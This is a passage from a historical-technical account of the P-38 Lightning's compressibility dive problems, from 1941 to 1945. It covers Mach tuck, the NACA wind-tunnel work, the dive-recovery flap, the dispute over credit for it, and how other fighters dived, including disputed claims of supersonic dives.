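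Buffeting, however, was a real fault. Pilots reported both buffeting and the compressibility trouble as "tail shake", so the engineers could not tell them apart from the reports alone. The likely source of the buffeting was the corner where the wing met the pilot's pod. The wing was thickest there in proportion to its chord, and the air sped up by about 40 percent. If an aircraft flew at 500 mph at 25,000 feet, the air in that corner would move at about 700 mph, which is faster than sound. The 40 percent figure also fits Lockheed's estimate of the critical Mach number, since the air in the corner would reach the speed of sound when the aircraft was at about Mach 0.68.

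Lockheed tried slots in the wing's leading edge and various fillets, which are curved fairings that fill in a corner so that air can follow the surface more easily. A fillet from wind-tunnel test 15 cured the buffeting. Lockheed fitted it from the P-38E onwards and sent kits to squadrons with earlier aircraft.

The fillet removed a fault that appeared at lower speeds but not the one that was trapping pilots. In steep dives the stick still locked and the tail still shook, according to Plane & Pilot. The remaining shaking was probably also buffeting in the strict sense, but caused by a shock stall on the wing itself, which a better-shaped corner cannot prevent.

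### Servo tabs

In November 1941 Lockheed's engineers tried to fix the locked stick by fitting spring-loaded servo tabs to the back edge of the elevator. These worked like trim tabs, but they began to move when the pilot's pull on the control yoke passed 30 pounds, and the air pushing on them multiplied the pilot's effort.

The idea came from pilots' reports. They could not pull hard enough, and Gilkey had escaped his dive with a tab that used the airflow. A servo tab would do the same thing automatically. But it did not address why the nose had dropped, and if the elevator had lost much of its power to raise the nose, making it easier to move might not be enough.

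The servo tabs also brought a new danger. Their force grew with dynamic pressure, so tabs strong enough to help in thin air at high speed could be far too strong at lower altitude. The YP-38 weighed 13,500 pounds and had 327.5 square feet of wing, or about 41 pounds per square foot. At 400 mph and 3,500 feet, dynamic pressure is about 370 pounds per square foot, so a lift coefficient of 1.0 would produce lift of nine times the aircraft's weight. A sudden pull loads the tail before the wing, because the elevator pushes the tail down before the nose rises. A heavy stick normally protects the structure by making such a pull difficult, and the servo tabs removed some of that protection.

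Lockheed knew about the risk. The engineers gave the test pilot, Ralph Virden, a fixed sequence of tests to fly at high altitude and told him to limit his speed and avoid abrupt manoeuvres in the denser air below. They taped a note saying so to the instrument panel.

### The death of Ralph Virden

Virden had flown more than 15,000 hours, many of them as a mail and airline pilot, and his colleagues considered him Lockheed's best pilot in power dives. On 4 November 1941 he took up the first YP-38 and completed the test sequence. About 15 minutes later, people on the ground saw the aircraft dive steeply and then pull out hard. The tail came off at about 3,500 feet, and the aircraft crashed into a house in Glendale, killing Virden.

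Writers disagree about the cause of Virden's accident. Anderson calls him the first person to die from the effects of compressibility, and writes that the YP-38 had gone well past its critical Mach number in a power dive. A short HistoryNet account says that Virden could not pull out of one of the dives. Neither says that the servo tabs contributed. Plane & Pilot, however, attributes his death to a pull-out at high load in an aircraft fitted with the tabs. This Day in Aviation combines the two explanations, describing shock waves that made the tail ineffective and then saying that the tabs made the elevator too effective. Both statements can be true only if they refer to different moments, with the elevator almost useless at high altitude and powerful lower down.

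The best evidence from the day is the *Los Angeles Times* report of 5 November, which This Day in Aviation reprints in part. Witnesses told the newspaper that the aircraft was flying west near its top speed, unofficially between 400 and 500 mph, when the tail "simply floated away". The aircraft seemed to speed up, glided down to about 1,500 feet, went into a flat spin, turned over and fell. The tail landed several blocks from the crash.

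This does not fit the account of a pilot held in a dive all the way to the ground, because that aircraft would have hit at high speed and probably in one piece. The height also counts against that account. At 3,500 feet, an aircraft flying at 400 to 500 mph would be at roughly Mach 0.53 to 0.66, below its critical Mach number of 0.68, which is about 510 mph at that height. Pilots who lost control at altitude also tended to regain it higher than this.

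The evidence is not conclusive. People on the ground estimated the speeds, and a hard pull-out lowers the critical Mach number, so there may have been shock waves on the wing when the tail failed. None of the accounts explains why Virden dived again after he had finished the tests. He may have entered the dive deliberately, or he may have lost control higher up and recovered too abruptly with the help of the tabs.

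The most likely immediate cause of the accident is that the tail broke under the load of a pull-out that the servo tabs had made too easy. Lockheed had fitted the tabs because of compressibility, so Anderson's description is right in that indirect sense. But Virden seems to have had too much control over the elevator at the end, while the other pilots had too little, so it would be misleading to count the accident as a case of Mach tuck.

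Lockheed's engineers concluded that servo tabs would not solve the problem. The Army still suspected flutter and told the company to look more closely at the tail. Lockheed also consulted outside aerodynamicists, including Theodore von Kármán of the California Institute of Technology, but they could not explain the dives either. Lockheed's own new wind tunnel was too slow to reproduce them.

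## Finding the cause of the tuck and fixing it, 1941 to 1944

The NACA's 8-foot tunnel at Langley, unlike Lockheed's, was fast enough to study the P-38's dives. Its airstream reached about 575 mph, or Mach 0.75, which was above the aircraft's estimated critical Mach number. Johnson asked the NACA for time in this tunnel but at first did not get it. According to Anderson's chapter in Spencer, the agency worried that the model might come loose and damage a tunnel it needed for the whole wartime programme. The worry was reasonable, because the model thrashed violently in a few preliminary tests. Johnson then went to General Henry "Hap" Arnold, the head of the Army Air Forces, who guaranteed that the Army would repair any damage. Full testing began in December 1941, a few weeks after Virden's death.

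### The tests at Langley and Ames

Lockheed supplied a model at one-sixth scale, and John Stack directed the work. Shock waves appeared on the upper surface of the wing, lift fell and drag rose, much as Stack had seen on aerofoils since 1934. But the earlier models had no tail. Stack concluded that the P-38's wing deflected less air downward once the shock waves formed, so the air met the tail at a larger angle and the tail pushed the nose down.

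Langley's engineers also put a full-size YP-38 in a wind tunnel, though its airflow was far too slow to produce shock waves. They reported on the plane's buffeting and diving in March 1942, and Eugene Draley reported on the high-speed model tests in May.

The model had a wingspan of 8.66 feet, too wide for Langley's 8-foot tunnel, so Langley must have left off the tips or run them into the walls. Either would have changed the flow somewhat. The NACA's Ames laboratory had a 16-foot tunnel that could hold the whole wing, and the work moved there in 1942.

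Erickson (1942), in *Investigation of Diving Moments of a Pursuit Airplane*, tested the P-38 model up to Mach 0.75 at Ames. He found that replacing the aircraft's short pod with a long, symmetrical fuselage would make it easier to recover from a dive. But the new fuselage did not solve the problem at every lift coefficient, so the NACA sent the model back for a second round of tests. Erickson (1943), in *Wind-Tunnel Investigation of Devices for Improving the Diving Characteristics of Airplanes*, then compared flaps under the wing, a movable stabiliser and changes to the wing's shape.

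### From the shock wave to the dive

The P-38's wing was thickest between the booms, and both this thickness and the pilot's pod sped up the air there. The centre section therefore reached its critical Mach number before the rest of the wing. A shock wave formed, the flow separated behind it, and the centre section lost lift while the outer wing still worked normally.

To keep the same total lift, the aircraft had to fly at a larger angle of attack, with the outer wing carrying more of the weight and the centre section less. The horizontal tail lay between the booms, directly behind the centre section, where the downwash had fallen most. The tail's angle to the air is the angle of attack plus the stabiliser setting minus the downwash angle, so the larger angle of attack and the reduced downwash both increased it. The tail produced more lift, and because it sat far behind the centre of gravity,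 this lift pushed the nose down.

The pitching-moment coefficient, C_m, is the turning effect on the aircraft divided by dynamic pressure, wing area and average chord. A positive value raises the nose. In simplified form it is

C_m = C_m(without tail) − (S_t × l_t)/(S_w × c_w) × a_t × α_t

where α_t is the tail's angle to the air and the other symbols have the same meaning as in Hood and Allen's stability formula.

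Erickson measured the last term. When he reduced the stabiliser's setting by 2 degrees, the pitching-moment coefficient rose by about 0.1 at every speed he tested, so each extra degree at the tail lowers the coefficient by about 0.05.

Suppose a P-38 is in a shallow dive at 30,000 feet and Mach 0.725. With 45 pounds of weight per square foot of wing, it needs a lift coefficient of about 0.20 for lift to equal weight. The angles in the table are invented for illustration, but the last row uses Erickson's measured value.

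| | Without the shock wave's effect | With the centre section shock-stalled |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack, measured from the angle of zero lift | 2.0° | 3.2° |
| Downwash angle at the tail | 0.8° | 0.5° |
| Tail's angle to the air, with the stabiliser at zero | 1.2° | 2.7° |
| Tail's part of the pitching-moment coefficient | −0.060 | −0.135 |

The shock wave has added −0.075 to the pitching-moment coefficient, so the nose drops. As it drops, the angle of attack falls, which reduces the tail's extra lift until the aircraft balances again at a lower lift coefficient. Erickson found that at Mach 0.725 a change of 0.1 in the pitching-moment coefficient shifted the lift coefficient at which the aircraft balanced by about 0.2. The aircraft in the example therefore settles at a lift coefficient of 0.05 instead of 0.20, and its lift is only a quarter of its weight. Its flight path begins to steepen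 by about 2 degrees every second, although the pilot has not moved the stick. The aircraft accelerates on the steeper path, which raises its Mach number and strengthens the tuck.

The example probably understates what happened on the P-38, because the shock waves also changed the angle at which the wing produced no lift. Hood and Allen found that each model they studied had one lift coefficient at which its trim hardly changed as the Mach number rose. Above that value, the aircraft pitched nose-down. The P-38's value was slightly negative, so the aircraft still tended to pitch nose-down in a vertical dive, where lift is zero, and could have gone past the vertical.

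Other aircraft behaved differently. Turner and colleagues found that their single-engine fighter tended to pitch nose-down at moderate lift coefficients but nose-up at the very low lift coefficients of a straight dive. A fighter could therefore be hard to pull out of a dive even if it did not tuck into one. At 15,000 feet, near the fighter's maximum speed, the pilot had to push with 69 pounds of force to keep it diving. About two-thirds of that force came from the elevator's fabric covering, which bulged out of shape at high speed.

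### Did the centre of lift move back?

Many popular histories, including the X-Hunters' *Lockheed P-38G (42-12937)*, instead attribute the tuck to shock waves that moved the wing's centre of lift towards the trailing edge, tipping the nose down. This is plausible, because the Bureau of Standards had measured a movement of this kind on blade sections in the 1920s, and it does push the nose down.

If a rearward shift in the wing's centre of lift caused most of the tuck, a model without a tail should still show most of it. At Ames, the P-38 model without its tail showed no appreciable change in stability up to the wing's critical Mach number. Above that speed its stability did change, but Hood and Allen described the change as small relative to the effect on the complete aircraft. The tailless model also became less stable, whereas a rearward shift in the centre of lift would have made it more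 stable.

Models of two other aircraft gave similar results. The XB-29, the prototype of Boeing's heavy bomber, changed even less than the P-38 with its tail off. The P-51B lost almost no stability up to Mach 0.775, where the test ended.

Flight tests led to the same conclusion. Turner and colleagues calculated from pressure measurements that balancing the change in the wing's own pitching moment took only a very small part of the elevator their pilot used. They attributed the diving tendency almost entirely to the tail's larger angle to the air, and suggested that a tailless aircraft might have less trouble at high Mach numbers than an ordinary one.

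These tests covered Mach numbers up to about 0.78. The centre of lift moves back a long way as a wing approaches supersonic speed, so the popular explanation may fit some later, faster aircraft well, though it is a poor explanation of the P-38.

### Why the pilot could not pull hard enough

The Ames tests showed that the P-38's elevator still worked at high speed, even though a pilot might be unable to move the stick. Up to Mach 0.725, the limit of those tests, one degree of elevator changed the aircraft's pitching moment by essentially the same amount as at low speed. The only exception Hood and Allen reported was an XB-29 model whose abnormally thick tail developed its own shock waves.

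Dynamic pressure is not a sufficient explanation either. It does make the elevator harder to hold at a given angle, but a fast aircraft needs less elevator for the same manoeuvre, and the two effects cancel. To see this, write the pull on the stick as

pull = k × q × elevator angle

where k depends on the elevator's size and shape and on the linkage to the stick. Suppose the pilot wants one extra g, which is extra lift equal to the aircraft's weight. The lift coefficient must rise by the wing loading (the weight per square foot of wing) divided by q, so

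extra elevator angle = (elevator angle per unit of lift coefficient) × (wing loading / q)

Multiplying the two gives

pull per g = k × wing loading × (elevator angle per unit of lift coefficient)

Dynamic pressure cancels out of this formula, so the stick force per g should not change with indicated speed. The fighter that Turner and colleagues tested matched this prediction, and its pilot had to pull 4 pounds per g at every indicated speed up to 290 mph.

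The last term changed at high Mach numbers because the aircraft became much more stable and resisted any change in its angle of attack. Raising the lift coefficient by 0.1 took about 0.35 degrees of elevator at low speed and more than 4 degrees at Mach 0.78. That is twelve times as much, so the formula's result rises from 4 pounds per g to about 47. Turner and colleagues calculated 45 pounds per g from the change in stability alone. They measured 61.5, and attributed the difference to the bulging fabric and the effect of compressibility on the elevator. A pull-out that needed 20 pounds of force at low speed would have needed about 300.

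The P-38 had a metal elevator, so it avoided the fabric problem, but it had the same stability problem. This also explains why Lockheed's servo tabs were not enough. Hood and Allen reported that such devices worked in tunnel tests of the XB-29 and Lockheed's C-69 transport, but noted that some aircraft would not recover even with a large elevator deflection. Erickson found that the P-38's elevator still produced its usual turning effect, but that this was too small to overcome the increase in stability.

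The stability disappeared again as the Mach number fell, which made recovery dangerous. A pull that added 1 g at Mach 0.78 would have been enough to produce about 15 g at 290 mph, far more than a fighter could withstand. Hood and Allen knew of several aircraft that had recovered so suddenly and violently at lower altitude that the pilot blacked out or the structure failed. Pilots had learned to avoid using trim tabs in a dive for this reason, but Turner and colleagues pointed out that holding a steady pull could have the same result.

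### A flap that was not a brake

The obvious remedy was a dive brake, which would add enough drag to keep the aircraft below the dangerous Mach numbers. Hood and Allen thought this generally unacceptable for fighters, whose pilots might need to dive fast in combat. Raising the critical Mach number far enough would have required very thin wings. The other options were to restore the pilot's control at high Mach numbers or to reduce the tuck itself.

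| Change to the P-38 | How it helped | Result in the Ames tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| Longer, symmetrical fuselage | Reduced the loss of lift on the centre section | Easier recovery up to Mach 0.75, but not at all lift coefficients |
| Thicker underside between the booms, about halfway back | Added lift on the centre section above Mach 0.675 | Relieved the tuck up to a lift coefficient of about 0.1 |
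| Movable stabiliser | Changed the tail's angle directly | Enough control up to Mach 0.74 |
| Flap under the wing, a third of the way back | Added lift and downwash | Enough control up to Mach 0.74 |

The thicker underside would have moved the P-38's settling point from a slightly negative lift coefficient to about 0.1. A P-38 in a vertical dive would then have tended to recover gently by itself, at about two-thirds of a g at 25,000 feet. Erickson thought Lockheed could apply this change to aircraft already in service, but it would not have helped the pilot pull out harder. He also tried reshaping the upper surface so that its shock wave would form earlier. Previous tests had shown the diving tendency starting to ease above Mach 0.75, and he hoped to make it ease at a lower speed. The improvement was too small to be useful.

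The flap was a narrow strip that hinged down from the wing's lower surface. Erickson tested several sizes about one-third and two-thirds of the way back from the leading edge, both inboard and outboard of the booms. The forward position worked better, and the inboard flaps worked much better than the outboard ones. An inboard flap one inch wide on the model had more effect on the pitching moment than an outboard one two inches wide.

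But the inboard and outboard flaps raised the wing's lift by almost the same amount. Erickson concluded that the inboard flaps probably did more because they had more effect on the downwash at the tail. This is further evidence against the popular explanation of the tuck, since a flap that worked only by changing the wing's lift would not have needed to sit in front of the tail.

The flap reversed each step of the tuck. It raised the pressure under the wing, which replaced lift that the shock wave had taken from the upper surface. The extra lift deflected more air downward, which reduced the tail's angle to the air, so the tail stopped holding the nose down. On a full-size P-38, Erickson's best flap arrangement would have been nine inches wide and run from the pod to the boom on each side. Lowering it by 45 degrees at Mach 0.725 raised by 0.55 the lift coefficient at which the aircraft balanced.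 At 25,000 feet that would give a 3.5 g pull-out from a vertical dive with the elevator at zero. Doing the same with the stabiliser would take about 5.5 degrees of movement, if its effect stayed proportional to the movement.

The flap worked without the aircraft having to slow down first. It added drag at some lift coefficients, but Erickson noted that he had not designed it as a brake. At high lift coefficients the model had less drag with the one-inch inboard flaps than without them, probably because the plain wing had to fly at a much larger angle to produce the same lift. Foss, who described the flap for Lockheed in 1978, wrote that it did not reduce the speed of the descent.

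Another advantage of the flap over trim tabs and a movable stabiliser was that its effect weakened as the Mach number fell, so a pilot who left it open too long was less likely to overload the aircraft lower down. It could still be dangerous in the dive itself. The one-inch flap had little effect at 7.5 degrees, but its effect grew quickly as the angle increased to 15 degrees, especially at higher Mach numbers. Erickson warned that pilots should operate it carefully.

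### Kelsey's accident and production

Lockheed fitted flaps to a P-38 and was flying with them by the spring of 1943. Colonel Benjamin Kelsey, one of the pilots, lost control in a high-speed dive and suddenly opened the flaps all the way. They tore off and probably hit the tail, which broke up. Kelsey escaped by parachute, but Lockheed lost its special test aircraft and all the instruments in it. Smith DeFrance, the head of the Ames laboratory, described the accident in a letter of 26 April that Anderson quotes.

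DeFrance had heard this "through the grapevine" and was angry with Lockheed at the time, so his account is not the best evidence. *Dive Flap Test*, by the X-Hunters, a group that researches aircraft crash sites, says Kelsey desperately applied full rudder and aileron before the tail broke up. The aircraft went into an inverted spin, one wing snapped off, and Kelsey was thrown clear. He landed near Calabasas, California, with a broken ankle. Both accounts say the tail failed, but they give different reasons.

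Erickson's measurements make DeFrance's explanation credible. With the flap at 45 degrees and Mach 0.74, the greatest pressure difference between its front and back was 1.3 times the dynamic pressure. At 20,000 feet this is about 485 pounds per square foot, or up to 360 pounds on each foot of length of a flap nine inches wide. Opening the flap suddenly would add a jolt to that load.

According to the X-Hunters, Lockheed test pilot Tony LeVier used a safer method. In dives from as high as 35,000 feet, he always opened the flap before the aircraft reached its critical speed. This kept him out of the tuck, whereas Kelsey seems to have used the flap to escape from one.

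Foss dates the flap's introduction on production aircraft to 1944, while the X-Hunters give late 1943. Either way, it arrived at least two and a half years after Gilkey's dive, and the engineers had probably understood the cause for more than half of that time. The production flaps worked electrically and opened almost at once, and Foss wrote that they let the P-38 dive faster than before.

### The dispute over credit

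Writing in 1985, Johnson claimed that the NACA "had contributed nothing to solving the problem" apart from letting Lockheed use its tunnel, and that it had done even this only under Army orders. He was right about how the tests began, since the NACA had put him off until Arnold gave his guarantee.

Anderson strongly disagrees with Johnson. He credits Stack's group at Langley with both the diagnosis and the flap, and argues that Johnson never understood how the flap worked. His evidence is that Johnson called the devices "external dive flaps or brakes" and said their purpose was to slow the aircraft to a safe speed. The Ames measurements show that this explanation was wrong. But Johnson also said, correctly, that flaps in the right place would make the nose come up, so he may have understood more than Anderson suggests.

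Anderson's own evidence also makes it doubtful that the flap came from Stack's group. In his April 1943 letter, DeFrance claimed the idea for himself. He had been reading a German report about the harmful effect of a flap on the lower surface of a wing, used as a dive brake, and realised the effect might be useful. He wrote to George Lewis, the NACA's director of aeronautical research, because he had heard that Lockheed wanted to patent the flap. He urged Lewis to prevent this, insisting that the flap was "not Lockheed's idea" and that the NACA had done the main development. Erickson's report supports his claim about the development, since it contains the systematic tests of the flap's size, angle and position.

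It is harder to tell whether Lockheed copied the flap. Hood and Allen date Erickson's report to 23 April, three days before DeFrance's letter, and Lockheed had already flown its flaps by then. DeFrance had heard that the flaps were about 33 percent of the way back on the centre section, almost exactly where Ames had found them most effective. Lockheed may well have seen the Ames results early, since it had supplied the model and the Army had commissioned the work. But its engineers could also have chosen that position because the wing's main beam was there to carry the load.

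This evidence suggests that Stack's group identified the cause, Ames measured it in detail and probably originated the flap, and Lockheed turned the flap into a working device. Foss, who worked for Lockheed, credited neither side.

### Johnson's withdrawn paper

The quarrel also concerned a paper that Johnson presented to the Institute of the Aeronautical Sciences in January 1943, on Lockheed's compressibility research and the solutions the company thought possible. The War Department had cleared the paper, and Johnson sent copies to other manufacturers who asked for them. Officials then recalled it and classified it as secret. DeFrance complained that Johnson had "lifted the data" in it from the Ames tests, but Anderson does not say who ordered the recall or whether the NACA was involved.

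The recall probably had little effect on companies that already had a copy or had heard the talk. It would have mattered more to designers who had done neither, and they had good reason to want the information. Hood and Allen wrote that tunnel tests had found similar difficulties in aircraft of several shapes. Their bulletin for designers on the causes and known remedies came out in November 1943, ten months after Johnson's talk, but it too was confidential and went only to an authorised group.

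Hood and Allen could not offer general rules for designing an aircraft to avoid the tuck. They advised manufacturers to test a model of every prototype in a high-speed tunnel before any pilot dived the aircraft beyond its wing's critical Mach number, and called this the only safe procedure. They also recommended the flap and the movable stabiliser, but did not know the highest Mach number at which either would still work.

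## Fighters flown past their tested speeds in combat, 1942 to 1945

Hood and Allen advised testing a model of every prototype before diving it, but their advice came too late for the main American fighters. When their bulletin appeared in November 1943, P-38s and P-47s were already fighting over Europe, and P-51s joined them the next month. The Army had ordered these aircraft in quantity before anyone knew how they would dive. According to This Day in Aviation's *13 November 1942*, the Army ordered more than 750 P-47 Thunderbolts from Republic Aviation in September 1940, a week after ordering the prototype, which first flew eight months later.

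Engineers then had to test aircraft that were already in service. The Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, Britain's main aeronautical laboratory, started a programme in early 1943 to find the highest Mach number each type could reach, according to the online discussion *Eric Brown's "Duels in the Sky"*. The types it dived included the P-38 and P-47.

### The advantage of a faster dive

A pilot with a height advantage could dive on an enemy, fire and escape before the enemy could turn. A pilot under attack could often roll over and dive away. In both cases the faster diver decided whether the fight continued, and a pilot with an enemy behind him had good reason to risk exceeding the placarded speed limit.

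The online discussion *Where US fighters failed over Europe* quotes a list of limiting Mach numbers from an unknown source. The list gives 0.65 for the P-38, 0.69 for the early P-47C, and, for the main German fighters, 0.75 for the Focke-Wulf 190 and 0.78 for the Messerschmitt 109G. At 25,000 feet, a difference of 0.10 in Mach number is about 69 mph. By these figures, a Focke-Wulf diving at its limit would pull about 1,000 feet ahead of a P-38 at its own limit in ten seconds, enough to escape effective gun range.

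Combat results did not always follow from the listed limits. According to the same discussion, the later P-47D could catch both German types in a dive, although the German aircraft accelerated better at first. This would be hard to explain if every pilot had stayed within these limits and every limit meant the same thing.

The figures in the list almost certainly do not all measure the same thing. Some are probably operating limits, and others are probably speeds at which a test pilot lost control. The list gives Mach 0.83 for the P-47N, a late model, but the speed limits for P-47N pilots quoted alongside the memo that Williams transcribed were 564 mph at sea level and 482 mph indicated at 10,000 feet, both about Mach 0.75.

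### How four fighters behaved

| Aircraft | Limiting Mach number in the list | Behaviour near the limit |
|---|---|---|
| P-38 | 0.65 | Nose drops, tail buffets, pilot cannot raise the nose |
| P-47C | 0.69 | Nose drops and the stick will not move |
| P-51B | 0.84 | Vibration that grows until parts break, with little tuck |
| Me 262A | 0.86 | Nose drops and the pilot cannot hold it up with the stick |

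The best test evidence is for the P-51D, which had much the same wing as the P-51B. According to the memo in Williams, pilots from Wright Field, the Army's flight-test centre in Ohio, made 31 dives in one P-51D between 3 August and 16 September 1944. The first problem was porpoising, a slow up-and-down swing of the nose, which began at about Mach 0.70. Pilots usually caused it by pulling unevenly, and made it worse by trying to correct it. The aircraft began to roll slightly at Mach 0.75, and the whole airframe started to vibrate at 0.76.

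The vibration became very heavy beyond Mach 0.80, which the engineers recommended as the limit. In dives to 0.84 and above, it buckled the skin of a wing flap, cracked a radiator and broke a hydraulic line. The engineers would still allow 0.83 in an extreme war emergency, if the pilot pulled out very gradually. A P-51 pilot who went past the limit risked breaking the aircraft but, unlike a P-38 pilot, usually still had control of the nose.

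Wing thickness explains only part of the difference. At the root, the P-51's wing thickness was about 15 percent of its chord, close to the 16 percent of the P-38's centre section. But the P-51's wing was thickest further back, so the air sped up more gradually and reached a lower peak speed. The P-51 and P-47 also had single fuselages, without the pod and engine housings that sped up the air over the P-38's centre section. A P-38 dive-test pilot quoted in the online discussion *P-38 Lightning vs P-51 Mustang* recalled that both "got away with it much better".

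The Messerschmitt 262, the first jet fighter in service, had a wing about 11 percent thick at the root and 9 percent near the tip. Its designers swept the leading edge back by about 18 degrees, mainly to balance the heavy engines. The thin wing raised the speed at which compressibility problems began, but Messerschmitt's test pilots found that above Mach 0.86 the nose dropped and they could not raise it with the stick.

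The Me 262 also flew closer to its limit in level flight, with a top speed of about 540 mph, or roughly Mach 0.76 at 20,000 feet. Its pilot could therefore fly faster in level flight than a P-38 pilot was allowed to dive, and needed only a shallow descent to get into difficulty.

### Germany and the Pacific

The P-38 had two speed limits, a structural limit of 420 mph indicated at any height and a Mach limit of about 0.68. In a dive, the pilot reached the Mach limit first above about 12,000 feet and the structural limit first below it.

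World War Wings' *P-38 Lightning Mach Limits and Other Issues* uses this to explain why the problem mattered less in the Pacific. Combat there tended to be at lower altitudes, and Japanese fighters dived poorly, so a P-38 could outdive most of them. Over Germany, P-38s escorted bombers at high altitude, where they cruised much closer to the Mach limit, and their opponents could dive faster.

The limits in the next table are indicated airspeeds in miles per hour. The handbook figures for the P-51D come from the online discussion *P-51 crit Mach-figure?*, and the last column gives the limits that Wright Field recommended after its dives.

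| Altitude (feet) | P-38 placard | P-51D handbook | P-51D, Wright Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 420 | 480 | 505 |
| 20,000 | 360 | 400 | 425 |
| 30,000 | 290 | 300 | 345 |

Until the tests, the two aircraft had almost the same official speed limit at 30,000 feet. The handbook figure for the P-51D is about Mach 0.70, so the engineers who wrote it had been cautious where they had little evidence. The results of 31 dives gave them grounds to raise the limit by 45 mph. Their memo is dated 9 October 1944, when Mustangs had been escorting bombers for about ten months.

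The dive limit's effect on the P-38's record in Europe is hard to separate from the effects of its engine and cooling problems at altitude. The Eighth Air Force, which flew the American bombing campaign from Britain, began replacing its P-47s with P-51s before it replaced its P-38s. This suggests that commanders did not consider the P-38's diving problem intolerable.

### Placards, trim and training

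A placard in the P-38's cockpit listed speed limits by height, equivalent to roughly Mach 0.66 to 0.68. A pilot who obeyed them would have avoided most of the trouble. But the airspeed dial had a single red line at 420 mph, and a pilot who relied on the dial alone at 30,000 feet would have been 130 mph past his limit when the needle reached it. Army instructors complained that many pilots did not understand the difference between indicated and true airspeed, which is nearly 200 mph at that height.

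The limit also fell when the pilot pulled up or turned hard, because a higher angle of attack lowers the critical Mach number. At high speed, a P-38 buffeted at only a few g. Even with the dive-recovery flap open, pilots were supposed to exceed the placard speeds by no more than 20 mph.

The Army instructed pilots who had dived too fast and lost control to cut the power, hold the stick steady with slight back pressure, add a few degrees of trim at most, and wait. A pilot could expect to fall 10,000 to 15,000 feet before he regained control and could begin to pull out. A 4 g pull-out from a vertical dive at 450 mph takes roughly another 4,000 feet. A pilot who lost control at 30,000 feet would probably survive, but one who lost control at 20,000 feet might have only 1,000 feet to spare.

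The right technique also differed between types, so a pilot who changed aircraft had to unlearn some habits. Cutting the power suddenly on a P-47 pushed the nose further down. Wright Field advised P-51 pilots to trim gradually as the dive began until the stick needed almost no force, and then to hold it still.

A naval order transcribed by Sinclair told all pilots, including trainees, to expect sudden changes in trim and stability, vibration, and sheets of vapour at high speed, particularly at altitude. Pilots learned less about the cause. Army instructions for the last P-38 models still described compressibility as largely a mystery, although Hood and Allen had explained the tuck in their confidential bulletin.

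Avoiding the dive was clearly the most reliable of these measures, but it was also the biggest handicap in combat. Trim could work, as it had for Gilkey, but it risked a violent recovery at lower altitude. There seem to be no accident figures from before and after the new training, so its effect is a matter of judgement.

### The supersonic Thunderbolts

On 13 November 1942, Lieutenants Harold Comstock and Roger Dyar used trim to save themselves while testing a new radio antenna on P-47s. Their fighter group was stationed near Republic's factory on Long Island, and Republic borrowed its pilots for test flights. Comstock climbed to an indicated 49,600 feet, found the controls responding poorly, and let the aircraft drop into a dive to avoid a spin.

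Below 40,000 feet, Comstock could not move the stick. He wound back the elevator trim, the nose began to rise after he passed 30,000 feet, and he recovered between 20,000 and 25,000. Dyar had the same experience. Republic's chief designer, Alexander Kartveli, questioned Comstock and made calculations, and the company announced that both men had exceeded the speed of sound. The Associated Press reported a speed of 725 mph. General Arnold then telegraphed the group that "there would be no more discussion about the dive".

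At 35,000 feet, 725 mph would be Mach 1.09. This Day in Aviation concludes that the aircraft almost certainly did not reach the speed of sound, and the best evidence for this comes from better-measured dives. In July 1944 Major Frederic Borsodi made full-power vertical dives from 40,000 feet in a P-51D, an aerodynamically cleaner aircraft than the P-47, and reached no more than Mach 0.86. Gasich and Clousing estimated that a P-39 diving from its ceiling would reach at most about Mach 0.80. After the war the test pilot Herbert Fisher made about 100 dives in a modified P-47 and reached Mach 0.83.

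A 1959 Air Force chronology repeated the figure of 725 mph but said the dive began at 35,000 feet, which is too low for that speed. Even falling straight down with no air resistance, a P-47 that started at its top level speed of 433 mph would need about 11,300 feet to reach 725 mph. It would then be at 23,700 feet, about the height at which Comstock had already recovered.

### Why the airspeed indicator misled them

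An airspeed indicator measures the difference between two pressures. A forward-facing pitot tube catches the oncoming air, and a small hole elsewhere on the aircraft, the static port, senses the pressure of the surrounding atmosphere. Three kinds of error can make a fast dive appear faster than it was.

The first error comes from the static port's position. If air flows past the port faster than the aircraft is flying, the pressure there is lower than that of the surrounding atmosphere, and the airspeed indicator reads too high. At ordinary speeds this error is small and engineers can correct for it. Near Mach 1 it changes quickly, especially if a shock wave crosses the port.

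The second is lag. Atmospheric pressure rises as the aircraft descends, but air takes time to flow through the tubing to the instrument. Engineers at Langley found that on most fighters the static side held much more air than the pitot side, so it lagged more and the needle read too high. In a vertical dive at Mach 0.80 through 30,000 feet, the outside pressure rises by about 23 pounds per square foot each second. If the static side were one second behind, the instruments would indicate Mach 0.84.

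The third error arises when someone converts the reading to true airspeed. The usual correction accounts for thin air but not for the compression of fast-moving air as it stops in the pitot tube. At Mach 0.80 and 30,000 feet, an aircraft's true airspeed is 543 mph, but its dial shows about 350 mph. Correcting that reading only for density gives 571 mph.

One second of lag and the density-only correction would together turn Mach 0.80 into about 0.89, not counting any error from the port's position. None of the accounts explains how Kartveli arrived at his figure, so these errors are only a likely explanation.

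The German pilot Hans Guido Mutke made a similar claim about a dive in a Me 262 on 9 April 1945. The aircraft shook violently, the airspeed needle stuck at the end of its scale, and for a few seconds the shaking stopped and he had control again. He landed with rivets missing and the wings distorted. He did not conclude that he had been supersonic until he read about Chuck Yeager's 1947 flight. The brief calm resembles later descriptions of supersonic flight, but nobody measured his speed independently, and Messerschmitt's tests give good reason to doubt him.

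### The BI rocket fighter

A pilot could meet the problem without diving, as the Soviet BI showed. This small plywood interceptor had a rocket engine that burned kerosene and nitric acid. On 27 March 1943 the test pilot Grigory Bakhchivandzhi took up the third prototype with orders to stay at 2,000 metres (6,600 feet) and fly until the fuel ran out, according to Afterburner's *Bereznyak-Isayev BI-1 / БИ-1*.

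This Day in Aviation's *27 March 1943* reports that the engine ran for 78 seconds, and that the aircraft suddenly pitched into a 50-degree dive and hit a frozen lake without pulling out. Estimates of its speed range from 750 to 900 kilometres per hour, or Mach 0.63 to 0.75 at that height. The dive would have lasted only 10 to 13 seconds, so Bakhchivandzhi could not wait for the Mach number to fall.

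Investigators first suspected that the engine's shutdown had thrown him forward onto the gunsight and knocked him out. This was reasonable, because the engine's full thrust was 10.8 kilonewtons and the aircraft weighed perhaps 900 kilograms without fuel, so drag could have slowed it at up to about 1.2 g once the thrust stopped.

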